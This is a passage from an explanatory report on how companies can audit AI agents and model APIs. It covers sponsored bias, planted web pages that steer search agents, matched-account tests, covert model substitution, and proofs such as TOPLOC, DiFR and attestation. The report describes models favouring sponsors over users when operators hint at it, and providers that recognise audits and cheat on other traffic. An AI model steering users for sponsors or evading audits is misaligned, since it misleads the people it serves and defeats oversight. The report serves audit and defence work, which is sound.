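| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models were less likely to choose products openly marked as advertising and more likely to choose products the shop endorsed, although a shop could endorse its own products. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. These are 2025 models, and the effects can change with an update. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release.

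Outsiders can also skew results by publishing misleading pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 44 questions, both with ordinary search results and with planted pages promoting a product. The runs with ordinary results provided a baseline for measuring how much the planted pages changed each answer. The models recommended the promoted product in 0.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) of manipulated cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected a legitimate product in eight of ten cases in a separate test without planted pages.

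The bias can also come from the component's operator. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models that they were booking assistants and suggested, but didn't firmly require, that they favour the company's sponsors. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. The team picked the sponsoring airlines at random, so a preference for particular airlines couldn't explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. If another firm's agent has instructions like these, the purchasing agent won't see them.

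A buyer can sometimes undo this bias by asking for a neutral comparison table first. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with and without this step. With it, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. The purchasing company could require its components to return every offer with its price and terms before recommending one, though this won't help if a component leaves an offer out.

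Maier and colleagues also found that a faulty audit can hide a large bias. They first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% where the original results implied about 65%. The model that judged the replies had used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning, so it returned no verdict and the program labelled every trial "unclear". An overseer can guard against such mistakes by telling a test model to favour Acme and checking that the audit flags the bias.

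Chatbots can steer people too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot led substantially more people to choose randomly sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. People who chose through the chatbot were not significantly less willing to keep the book instead of taking a dollar, so the experiments are stronger evidence of influence than of harm. They still give the purchasing company a reason not to rely on a manager's approval of the final recommendation as its only check.

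### Matched accounts

An overseer can test whether a service treats users unequally by creating accounts that differ in one respect and sending the same requests from each. Sandvig and colleagues call this a sock-puppet audit. The overseer controls all the information the service has about each account, which isn't possible in a survey of real users. If small firms in a survey report worse search results than large ones, for example, the reason may be that they search for different things.

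The main obstacles are legal. Invented accounts can break a service's terms, and Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that automated ones might also break American computer-crime law. They preferred to recruit real people to run specified requests and send in the results. A company checking its own supplier can use accounts it legitimately holds, such as those of two subsidiaries, or ask another customer to run the same requests.

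Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 matched accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 written personas, with 80 accounts per persona. The team randomly assigned each of these 80 accounts a standard profile or one with a different age, gender or location. All 80 followed the same rules for reacting to posts because the written persona did not change with the profile.

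Changing the profile had little effect on what X showed when averaged over all personas. But the effects on individual personas differed in size and direction, and about twice as many were statistically significant as expected by chance. A service that gives large customers better answers and small customers worse ones could likewise look fair on average.

### Recognisable and disguised traffic

A service may also discriminate by the content of a request, as Fable 5's original safeguard did. Network engineers have a well-tested way to detect this. The Wehe project, led by researchers at Northeastern University, checks whether internet providers slow down particular apps. As Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, explain, each test has four steps:

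1. The researchers record the data that an app such as YouTube exchanges while playing a video.
2. A volunteer's phone replays the recording to the project's own server. A provider that looks for YouTube traffic will recognise it.
3. The phone replays it again with every bit of the content inverted, so each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 a 0. The sizes and timings of the packets stay the same, but the content is no longer recognisable.
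4. The app compares the two sets of speeds.

Wehe runs the two replays one after the other in random order, so that a change in signal strength is unlikely to favour either consistently. It reports unequal treatment only if the speeds differ by more than chance would explain, the averages are at least 10% apart, and repeating the pair gives the same result.

Volunteers ran 1,045,413 tests in 2018 and early 2019. The team found throttling at 30 providers in seven countries, most often to 1.5 megabits per second. Tests with the team's own SIM cards on four large American networks matched the volunteers' results. Sprint and AT&T denied the findings, according to Northeastern University. One carrier slowed Amazon's video service only when the traffic was unencrypted, which suggests that its equipment had to read the content to recognise the service.

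T-Mobile let about the first seven megabytes of a Netflix video through at full speed and slowed the rest, so a short test would have missed the slowdown. Wehe can't detect a provider that singles out traffic by destination address, because its replays go to the project's server instead of Netflix's.

### The same request under two accounts

An overseer can combine matched accounts with replay to test a model API. Suppose the purchasing company sends 200 questions about contracts through its usual account and through a subsidiary's new one. It already knows the correct answers. It sends the two copies of each question close together, chooses at random which goes first, and adds a different order number to the start of each so that the provider can't reuse a cached result. The company records speed, token counts and quality:

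| | Usual account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per answer | 9.1 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Median input tokens | 21,400 | 21,400 |
| Median output tokens | 310 | 540 |
| Correct answers | 164 | 178 |

The usual account gets much shorter answers than the new one, and they are less often correct. A test of speed alone would have missed both differences. If the new account alone answered 20 questions correctly and the usual account alone answered six correctly, McNemar's statistic is 7.5 and the p-value is about 0.6%. The equal input token counts don't rule out a shortened context, because a gateway could count the tokens before cutting the text.

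The company can run the same comparison between busy and quiet hours, or between requests with and without a stated purpose. Content is harder to disguise than it was for Wehe, because a model can't answer a request whose bits have been inverted. The overseer can change names, products and other details that shouldn't affect the answer, but the changed request may be easier or harder than the original.

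A reference helps to show how much of a gap comes from the wording of the questions. Suppose the API answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 62% when the words "for a product that competes with yours" are added. If the reference scores 80% and 78% on the same questions, the added words explain two points of the 18-point gap. The other 16 need another explanation, such as a hidden policy. The overseer should test with requests typical of the company's normal work and should not disguise requests to get round a safety filter that the provider has disclosed.

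If the requests go through a gateway, sending the same pairs directly to the provider shows where the unequal treatment begins. Network researchers have had to infer the location of throttling from outside the network. The Internet Society describes an extension of Wehe that located the throttling in four of five American networks with 85% accuracy. It failed on the fifth because that network delayed its throttling.

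### When a difference is legitimate

Users often want a service to treat them differently from other users. A buyer in Lyon should see French delivery costs, and a customer who pays for a faster tier should get faster replies. An audit that counted every difference as a fault would flag the majority of useful services.

The overseer can reduce this problem by giving both accounts the same location, payment tier, settings and history. If a difference remains and the provider hasn't disclosed a reason for it, the overseer can check whether it helps the customer. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64.1% of the time and to apparently poor ones 48.6% of the time. The wealthy users got nothing extra for the money, so the difference served only the seller, even if one could call it personalisation because they could better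 afford the fare.

### When many tests produce a chance finding

As with probes on many topics, testing each extra attribute adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 attributes tested at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The results from X illustrate the problem. If twice as many effects are significant as chance predicts, roughly half of them are probably flukes, and the count alone doesn't show which ones.

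The overseer can divide the 5% threshold by the number of attributes, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. The Acme result, at 0.55%, would then fail, although it would pass easily if Acme were the only supplier the company had planned to test. The company should therefore write down its main suspicion before collecting any data and treat anything else it finds as a lead.

A lead from the first test needs a second test with new requests. If the true effect is as large as it first appeared, another 400 pairs would confirm it about 80% of the time at the 5% significance threshold. But the most striking of 20 results usually overstates the true effect, so 800 pairs would be safer.

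## Getting proof from the provider

A customer who tests a model API from outside sees only its replies, and a dishonest provider can try to make those replies pass the tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the common tests against several ways of cheating.

### What the outside tests missed

The team trained classifiers to distinguish text from each of four models from text by its 8-bit copy. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy on unrelated models and about 80% on different-sized models from one series. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family but not its size or precision.

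Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantized models. Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% on school mathematics and its 8-bit copy scored 87.5%, while on graduate-level science questions the copy scored higher. Quantizing the smaller Llama-3-8B lowered its score on a harder mathematics test by about five points, but a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting could blame a gap like that on temperature.

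A provider can weaken the evidence further by sending only some requests to the cheaper copy. Model Equality Testing could sometimes detect 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When the copy wrote only 20% of the replies, the test detected it about 5% of the time, which is no more often than it flags an honest provider. Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, but they varied between GPUs and serving programs even when the weights were the same.

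Cai and colleagues argue that a provider could answer known benchmark questions with the real model and everything else with a cheaper one, though they did not measure how well a provider could recognise test queries. They conclude that no software method lets users reliably audit a determined adversary. The abstract of the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable".

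That verdict now looks too broad for small or partial substitutions. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning because it compares an endpoint with its own past and averages out much of the noise. API-TAIL usually detects a substitute that answers one request in ten. *KBF* detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment and rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates what share of requests a gateway diverts. According to its analysis, the number of queries needed can grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the diverted share, instead of 1/ε<sup>2</sup>. At that rate, detecting a 10% share takes about ten times as many queries as detecting a 100% share, instead of a hundred times as many.

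Nobody has solved the problem of providers recognising when they are being tested. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, also show that providers can imitate a model's fingerprint. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026) describes audits based only on output as having limited robustness. An overseer who needs more certainty has to ask the provider for evidence.

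### Trusted execution environments

Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are areas of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the memory inside with keys that the operator never has. Recent Nvidia GPUs can join the protected area over an encrypted link, so a whole language model can run there. The team built such a service, which works as follows:

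1. The processor starts the provider's software in a protected virtual machine and *measures* it. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the input, from the core of the operating system, the startup files and the startup settings.
2. A program among the startup files checks the contents of the disk, including the program that runs the model. That program in turn checks the hash of the model's weights.
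3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside the protected area.
4. The processor *signs* an attestation report containing the measurement. The report also has to cover the public key, since otherwise a provider could show a genuine report while answering from another machine.
5. The client *checks* that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches one calculated from the published software, and that its own connection uses the key in the report.

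The provider has to publish the software that runs the model but can keep the weights private. Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open-weight model, but for a proprietary one the client can confirm only that the same name always goes with the same hash. That would expose a later substitution, but not a model that was worse than advertised from the start.

The last check also matters for the purchasing company because it buys through a gateway. If the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the gateway can shorten the contract before passing it on, and the protected machine will process the shortened version. The agent has to encrypt its request with the key from the report so that the gateway can forward the request but not read or change it.

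The slowdown is small when the machine is busy. On an H100 GPU running Llama-3-8B, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of throughput with one request at a time and 3% with 64 at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4–8% on the same type of GPU, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard configurations. The GPU calculates as fast as before. The delay comes mostly from communication, since each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Software that sends 181 instructions for each step of a reply incurs this delay 181 times, unless it bundles them into one. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing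 company, and they measured only performance, not whether the protection holds.

A client who relies on attestation has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the client must then trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and its chips' resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. This kind of attestation also ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

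### Recomputing a reply with TOPLOC

Someone who has the weights can check a reply by running the model again. This takes less time than the original run because the model generates a reply one token at a time, while a verifier can process all the reply's tokens together. But machines round numbers differently, so even an honest provider's reply may not match the verifier's result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies.

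*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while choosing each token. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, which rounding affects least. A small value can be the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and rounding can erase that difference. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 5.004 − 5.001 comes out as 0 instead of 0.003.

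To save space, the provider stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, instead of the positions and values themselves. Putting a position into the polynomial gives back its value. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full layer of an 8-billion-parameter model.

The verifier recomputes the layer and compares it with the record. Computers store a number in two parts, an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. In the team's tests, this threshold left room on both sides:

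| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPU or the serving software | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid talking about poverty | At least 74 |
| The model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. It added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider of a 13-billion-parameter model, and each check took 81 milliseconds. But Ong and colleagues concede that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model differ only slightly, and Karvonen and colleagues report that a single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization.

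TOPLOC also can't show which model chose the words. A provider could write the reply with a small model, then run the large one over the finished text and record its activations. This would probably still save money, since Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput for processing finished text at three to five times that for writing it. They nevertheless argue that it cancels the savings, because the large model still has to process everything.

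*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a project that trained a model with the help of strangers' computers. The project can check a random sample of the work and penalise failures.

### Recomputing the choice of words with DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues close the gap with Token-DiFR, a method in which the provider and the verifier share a random seed. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score. The serving program adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed and weights should nearly always pick the same token.

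Suppose the verifier's copy gives "firm" a score of 2.1 and "soft" 1.9, and the seed adds −0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.8 and 2.3, so the reply should contain "soft". If the provider returned "firm", the divergence at that token is 0.5. An honest provider's machine may also pick a different token, but usually only when two totals are almost tied. If they are 2.30 and 2.31, the divergence is 0.01. The verifier averages the divergences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted machines.

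Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the method separated a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within about 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, storing the model's memory of the conversation less precisely. For one model, differences between two types of GPU hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but the method could detect the change when the verifier used the same type of GPU as the provider.

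As with API-TAIL, someone has to decide which differences count as honest. A serving program from Hugging Face diverged from the others about as much as the less precise memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main honest group and reported it separately.

Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, but the provider has to accept a seed from the customer and reveal how it adds the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so a customer with the weights of an open model can use the method today. However, a dishonest provider could then behave honestly for temperature-zero requests and cheat on the rest. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations as TOPLOC does. It can detect a 4-bit model from two tokens and sends 25–75% less data than earlier methods, but it also can't show which model chose the words.

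If every machine produced identical results, the verifier could look for an exact match. *Vosti* (2026) describes a serving system that comes close, with computer-checked proofs that batch size and scheduling don't affect a request's results. Different hardware or software could still change the results.

### SVIP and zero-knowledge proofs

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for marketplaces where people rent out spare computers. A customer who can't run a large model could use it. The provider returns a short code that a small network derives from the model's activations, and the customer checks whether the code fits a label that depends on the prompt and on a secret the provider doesn't have. Each check takes less than 0.01 seconds. The test wrongly rejected the right model in 3.0–4.4% of requests and accepted a smaller one in less than 3%, so the customer should judge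 a provider on many requests.

Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone confirm a calculation without seeing its secret inputs. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof that a model with those weights produces the given reply to the given prompt. Like Freivalds' check, the proof relies on random challenges that a false result is extremely unlikely to pass.

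In 2024, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 13 minutes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. That is still more than 40 times as long as running the model, and the proof takes up 135 megabytes. The system also requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's first choice of token matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time, so a provider that served it would have to disclose it as an altered model. Sable is closely related to zero-knowledge methods but is not zero-knowledge itself. About 20,000 proofs could reveal the model's weights, so it suits only open models.

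Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can produce proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, but it covers windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks a single token of the reply. If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Song's prototype leaves the ordinary model unchanged and proves only a random sample of the calculations. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass.

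The methods therefore support quite different claims:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The measured software and weights produced the reply | Whether the hardware is secure |
| TOPLOC | The activations fit the named model, the agreed prompt and the reply | Which model chose the words |
| Token-DiFR | The named model would choose these words with this seed | Small changes, if honest machines vary a lot |
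| SVIP | The named model probably processed the prompt | Which model wrote the reply |
| Sable | The whole-number model gives exactly this reply | How well that model compares with the ordinary one |

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds that proving a later replay is not evidence that the same calculation ran when the customer first asked.

Even a perfect proof would have caught only one of Tuesday's four faults, the smaller model. It would not show that the price of $118 was current, and Song says the system does not guarantee that tool outputs are true. The company also has to compare the prompt in the proof with the one it sent, because a valid proof can cover a prompt that a gateway has rewritten. A proof that the advertised model ran does not show whether that model is good at comparing suppliers, so the company still needs known-answer probes to test this.

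### Records, notices and contracts

Most providers offer none of these proofs, but many could easily supply weaker evidence. A pinned version is a model name with a date or number that the provider promises not to change. If log-probability tracking raises an alarm on a pinned version, the customer can point to a broken promise, whereas an alarm on a name like "latest" may reflect an ordinary update. Change notices similarly help customers tell announced changes to settings from unannounced ones. Cai and colleagues ask providers to state exact versions, including any quantization.

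When a provider refuses a request or passes it to a weaker model, it should return a machine-readable reason. The agent can then try another service or ask a person, and the overseer can count how often this happens. Fable 5's users could do neither until Anthropic reversed its policy. A status page is less useful for silent faults, since a provider can only list problems it knows about and chooses to publish. It can still help to date a fault. If a cumulative-sum chart began to rise on the day of a listed incident, the overseer can ask the provider about that incident.

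The best evidence of a chair's price would be a quote that the supplier has digitally signed, containing the product code, price, issue date and expiry date. If the database altered the price, the signature would no longer match. If it returned last week's quote for $118, the expiry date could show that the quote was no longer valid. The supplier might sign a wrong price by mistake, but the company could then try to hold the supplier to the offer.

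A model provider that signs a receipt saying "model X, full context, no added prompt" can't later deny having said so, which gives the customer a much stronger claim if an auditor finds otherwise. Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect, and that is a fair objection to treating them as proof.

A contract can give the customer the right to an independent audit. The auditor could use Token-DiFR to recompute past replies, working on the provider's premises with the proprietary weights, which the customer will never get. The customer should choose the replies from its own records so that the provider can't select the good ones, and the contract should require the provider to keep the seeds and settings. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Several customers could pay for one audit together.

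### The provider's reasons for refusing

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit what they reveal. According to Song, a proof would have to hide details such as a model's size and structure, number formats, hidden prompts and private reasoning. Even a missing proof can leak information if the provider's ability to produce one depends on what happened inside the model. Revealing log probabilities carries a similar risk. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output scores, which can reveal details of its design. The restriction made auditing harder, but it doesn't show that those providers had anything to hide from their customers.

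Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. At $3 per million tokens, a 4,096-token request costs about 1.2 cents, and a proof from Sable would cost five times as much. If customers asked for proof of only one request in 100, chosen after they received the replies, proofs would add only about 5% to the bill. A provider that often substituted another model would soon be asked for a proof it couldn't produce. Attestation costs even less, although the provider has to run suitable hardware and publish its serving software.

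Safety rules are the hardest case because people can probe a visible safeguard, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5, and a machine-readable reason for every refusal makes probing easier. The provider can reduce the problem by naming only a broad category, such as cybersecurity, and keeping the exact rule secret. It could also let an outside auditor see the flagged requests and measure how often the safeguard affects harmless ones, without revealing the filter's gaps to attackers.

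## Choosing the checks and acting on an alarm

Few providers supply proofs, and few companies can afford to run every outside check on every result. The overseer has to choose checks that cost less than the losses they prevent, and decide in advance what to do when one raises an alarm.

### What the checks cost

| Method | Detects | Needs | Extra calls | Delay | Money | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
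| Format, range and date checks | Malformed, impossible or outdated values | Rules, and dates in the replies | None | Almost none | Almost nothing | Plausible wrong values |
| Related requests | Missing or inconsistent results | A relation that healthy answers obey | At least 1 per test | One more reply | At least doubles the price of a tested call | Errors that affect all answers alike |
| Known-answer probes | Lower accuracy | Private questions with answers | About 70 for a 10-point drop, 670 for 3 points | Until the next batch | The calls, plus staff time | A component that recognises probes |
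| API-TAIL audit | Another model behind some or all requests | The advertised model's weights | 200 | 2–8 minutes of scoring | Under $0.16, plus the GPU | Close relatives of the model |
| Log-probability tracking | A changed model | An API that returns log probabilities | 1 an hour | About a day | $0.14 a year | Changes that don't affect the test prompt |
| Border inputs | A changed model | Visible text replies | 15 per test | Until the next test | $0.52 a year if hourly | Faults in a small share of requests |
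| Vote among three services | Errors they don't share | Independent services | 2 per request | The slowest reply | Roughly triples the bill | Shared mistakes |
| Paired bias test | Favouritism or unequal treatment | Requests that differ in one detail | 800 for 400 pairs | Hours or days | The calls | Details nobody thought to vary |
| Proof from the provider | Which model ran | The provider's cooperation | None | From almost none to minutes | From a few per cent extra to 6 cents or more per request | False data given to the right model |

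Most of these figures come from research trials, so a company's costs will differ. The figure for border inputs comes from the live endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. Finding the prompts for those endpoints cost another half a cent per endpoint.

The cheapest tests show only that something has changed, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking to decide when to investigate more thoroughly. They suspected slightly less than one change per endpoint per year overall. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, based on nearly seven endpoint-years of OpenAI data.

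A company can take a majority vote among three databases without tripling its bill if it queries the third only when the first two disagree. If they disagree 10% of the time, each question takes an average of 2.1 lookups instead of three. Patel and colleagues report a similar saving for the Six Sigma Agent, which requests more votes only when the first five are too divided. This happened in about 11% of steps and added about 18% to the cost. Making five simultaneous calls took about 47% longer than making one, because the program had to wait for the slowest reply.

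### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth running if the loss it prevents exceeds its own cost and the cost of its false alarms:

net gain per call = *pdL* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*aF*.

Here *p* is the share of results that are faulty, *d* the share of faults the check detects, and *L* the loss an alarm prevents. The check costs *c*, its false-alarm rate is *a*, and each false alarm costs *F*.

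Suppose 1% of results are faulty, a check detects 60% of them, and each undetected fault costs $10. The check then prevents an average loss of 6 cents per call. Suppose also that the check costs 2 cents per call to run and raises a false alarm on 2% of sound results. If each false alarm costs $1, that adds about 2 cents per call. The net gain is about 2 cents per call, or $200 over 10,000 calls.

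A moderate change in any one input can reverse the answer:

| Input | In the example | The check loses money if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 1% | below 0.66% |
| Detection rate | 60% | below 40% |
| Loss prevented | $10 | below $6.63 |
| Cost of the check | 2 cents | above 4 cents |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | above 4% |
| Cost of a false alarm | $1 | above $2.02 |

The cost of a false alarm is easy to underestimate. If a person paid $40 an hour spends five minutes on each one, every false alarm costs $3.33, and the check loses nearly 3 cents per call. *L* is easy to overestimate because it includes only losses that the company can still prevent, and an alarm that arrives after the chairs have shipped may prevent very little.

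Average quality is a poor guide to where checks are needed because it ignores how much each error costs. If a price database is wrong in 5% of lookups but each error costs 10 cents on average, even a perfect check would save only half a cent per lookup. A contract-summary agent that omits a vital clause from one contract in 1,000 looks far more reliable, but if each omission costs $5,000, the expected loss is $5 per contract. A $1 check that detects 60% of omissions and raises false alarms on 2% of contracts, at $10 each, would save a net $1.80 or so per contract. The company may not know how rare the omissions are. If it has seen none in 300 contracts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean an expected loss of $50 per contract.

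The possible loss also depends on what the agent is about to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. They point out that a check has value only if its result could change the action. As the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from going ahead, to checking first, to not acting.

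Suppose a chair's price has a 5% chance of being out of date, and holding the order costs $20. For $1, the agent can run a check that gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues' formulas imply that it should order immediately if a wrong price would cost less than about $84, and check first if it would cost between $84 and $3,240. Above $3,240, it should hold the order without checking, because a price that passes the check would still have a 0.6% chance of being wrong, and the expected loss would be about as much as the cost of holding. A perfect check would be worth up to $19 however large the order.

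Wang and colleagues tested a program based on this idea on simulated tasks with outdated memories. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and both approved every safe action and no harmful ones. In a second environment, it spent 21.3% less but completed slightly fewer tasks. The program was given each check's cost and reliability, which a company would have to estimate.

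### Adding a second check

The value of a second check is the additional loss it prevents. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) compares the extra cost of a better check with the product of the possible loss, the chance of a faulty input and the increase in the detection rate. In the $10 example, raising detection from 60% to 80% prevents another 2 cents of loss per call, so the second check must cost less than 2 cents per call, including the cost of its false alarms.

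A check can also have the same fault it is meant to catch. Suppose the company can check a price in a second database for 2 cents, which catches 60% of wrong prices when that database's feed is working but only 10% when the feed has frozen. Reading the supplier's website costs 4 cents and catches 70% in either case. With the same 1% fault rate and $10 loss, and ignoring false alarms, the website is the better choice under Anand and Singh's model once the chance of a frozen feed exceeds 20%. They tested switching between checks in this way only in simulations with invented costs. Switching gave no benefit when the same check was best whether or not the tool was degraded, or when the warning signal carried no information.

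### How often an alarm is right

The chance that an alarm is right depends on both the test and how common faults are. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints are faulty, and the overseer uses a test with 70% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the test flags 3.5 of the faulty endpoints and 4.75 of the 95 healthy ones, so only 42% of the endpoints it flags are faulty. An endpoint that passes still has a 1.6% chance of being faulty.

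A flag from the same test is much more likely to be right where faults are common. If 11 of 24 endpoints are faulty, as Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting of shadow APIs suggests, about 92% of the test's flags are right.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detection program flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 ordinary records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that too many false alarms would teach staff to ignore real ones. He noted that burglars do best to defeat an alarm system in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

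A test that detects more faults can therefore produce less reliable flags. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the real references, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 15%. If 2% of references were invented, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right, compared with 11% of Claude's. Claude would still be the better choice if missing an invented reference were much worse than having to review a flag.

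The team did better with a two-stage check, in which a program settled the clear cases and a language model judged the rest. It caught 99% of the invented references with a 3.7% false-alarm rate, so about 35% of its flags would be right. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. They say a person should still review every flag.

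### Confirming an alarm

Security teams have long known that acting on every alarm wastes effort when faults are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the test useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to resolve this dilemma. Similarly, an overseer can have the agent hold any irreversible order while a second test runs.

If the second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it flags 2.45 of the 3.5 faulty endpoints and 0.24 of the 4.75 healthy ones. About 91% of the endpoints that fail both tests are faulty. But requiring two failures lowers the overall power to 49%, so the overseer should keep watching endpoints that failed only once.

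Repeating the same test rarely gives independent evidence. If half of the false alarms came from a harmless system prompt that triggers the test every time, only about 50% of the endpoints that fail twice would be at fault. The overseer should confirm an alarm with a different method, such as using known-answer probes after a border-input alarm.

The right method also depends on what the overseer needs to know. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the three Gemini endpoints, a mismatched fingerprint was associated with accuracy about 7.7 points lower, but the result was only borderline significant. Probes would show whether the company's work has suffered, whereas a second identity test would only confirm that the model is different.

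### Finding the source

To locate the fault, the overseer replays the same requests and replaces one layer at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent normally answers 90% of its 200 probes correctly, and the overseer gets these results after an alarm:

| Replaced layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 156 of 200 |
| Agent software, with last month's version | 158 of 200 |
| Data sources, with saved copies that a person has checked | 155 of 200 |
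| Gateway, with a direct connection to the provider | 180 of 200 |

Only bypassing the gateway restored the normal score, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons. If the direct connection had also scored badly, the overseer could have tried another host of the same model, then another version of the model.

Faults can come and go, as the Claude Code faults did, so the overseer should alternate between the original setup and the replacement instead of testing one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. If no single replacement helps, two layers may be at fault, and the overseer should replace layers two at a time.

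### Falling back and redoing earlier work

The company can then switch to a backup that has already passed the same probes and doesn't depend on the faulty component. Another gateway that buys from the same reseller is a poor backup. If no suitable backup exists, the agent should stop the affected tasks or prepare orders for a person to complete.

Next, the overseer looks for earlier work that used the suspect results. The search should start when the fault probably began, which was about six weeks before the alarm in the earlier cumulative-sum example. The overseer should list every order that has used the component since then, starting with large orders that the company can still change.

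If there are 600 affected orders, the overseer can redo the decisions on 60 chosen at random. If none of them changes, the share of wrong decisions is probably below 5%. That may justify leaving the small orders alone, but not the large ones.

Wrong results can also stay in the agent's memory after the provider fixes the fault. An agent that saved the $118 price in its notes may use it again next month. Adding the correct price may not be enough, so the overseer should delete the old entry or mark it as invalid. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark of outdated memories on which the best model scored only 55.2%, even when it had retrieved the newer evidence.

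### Reporting to the provider

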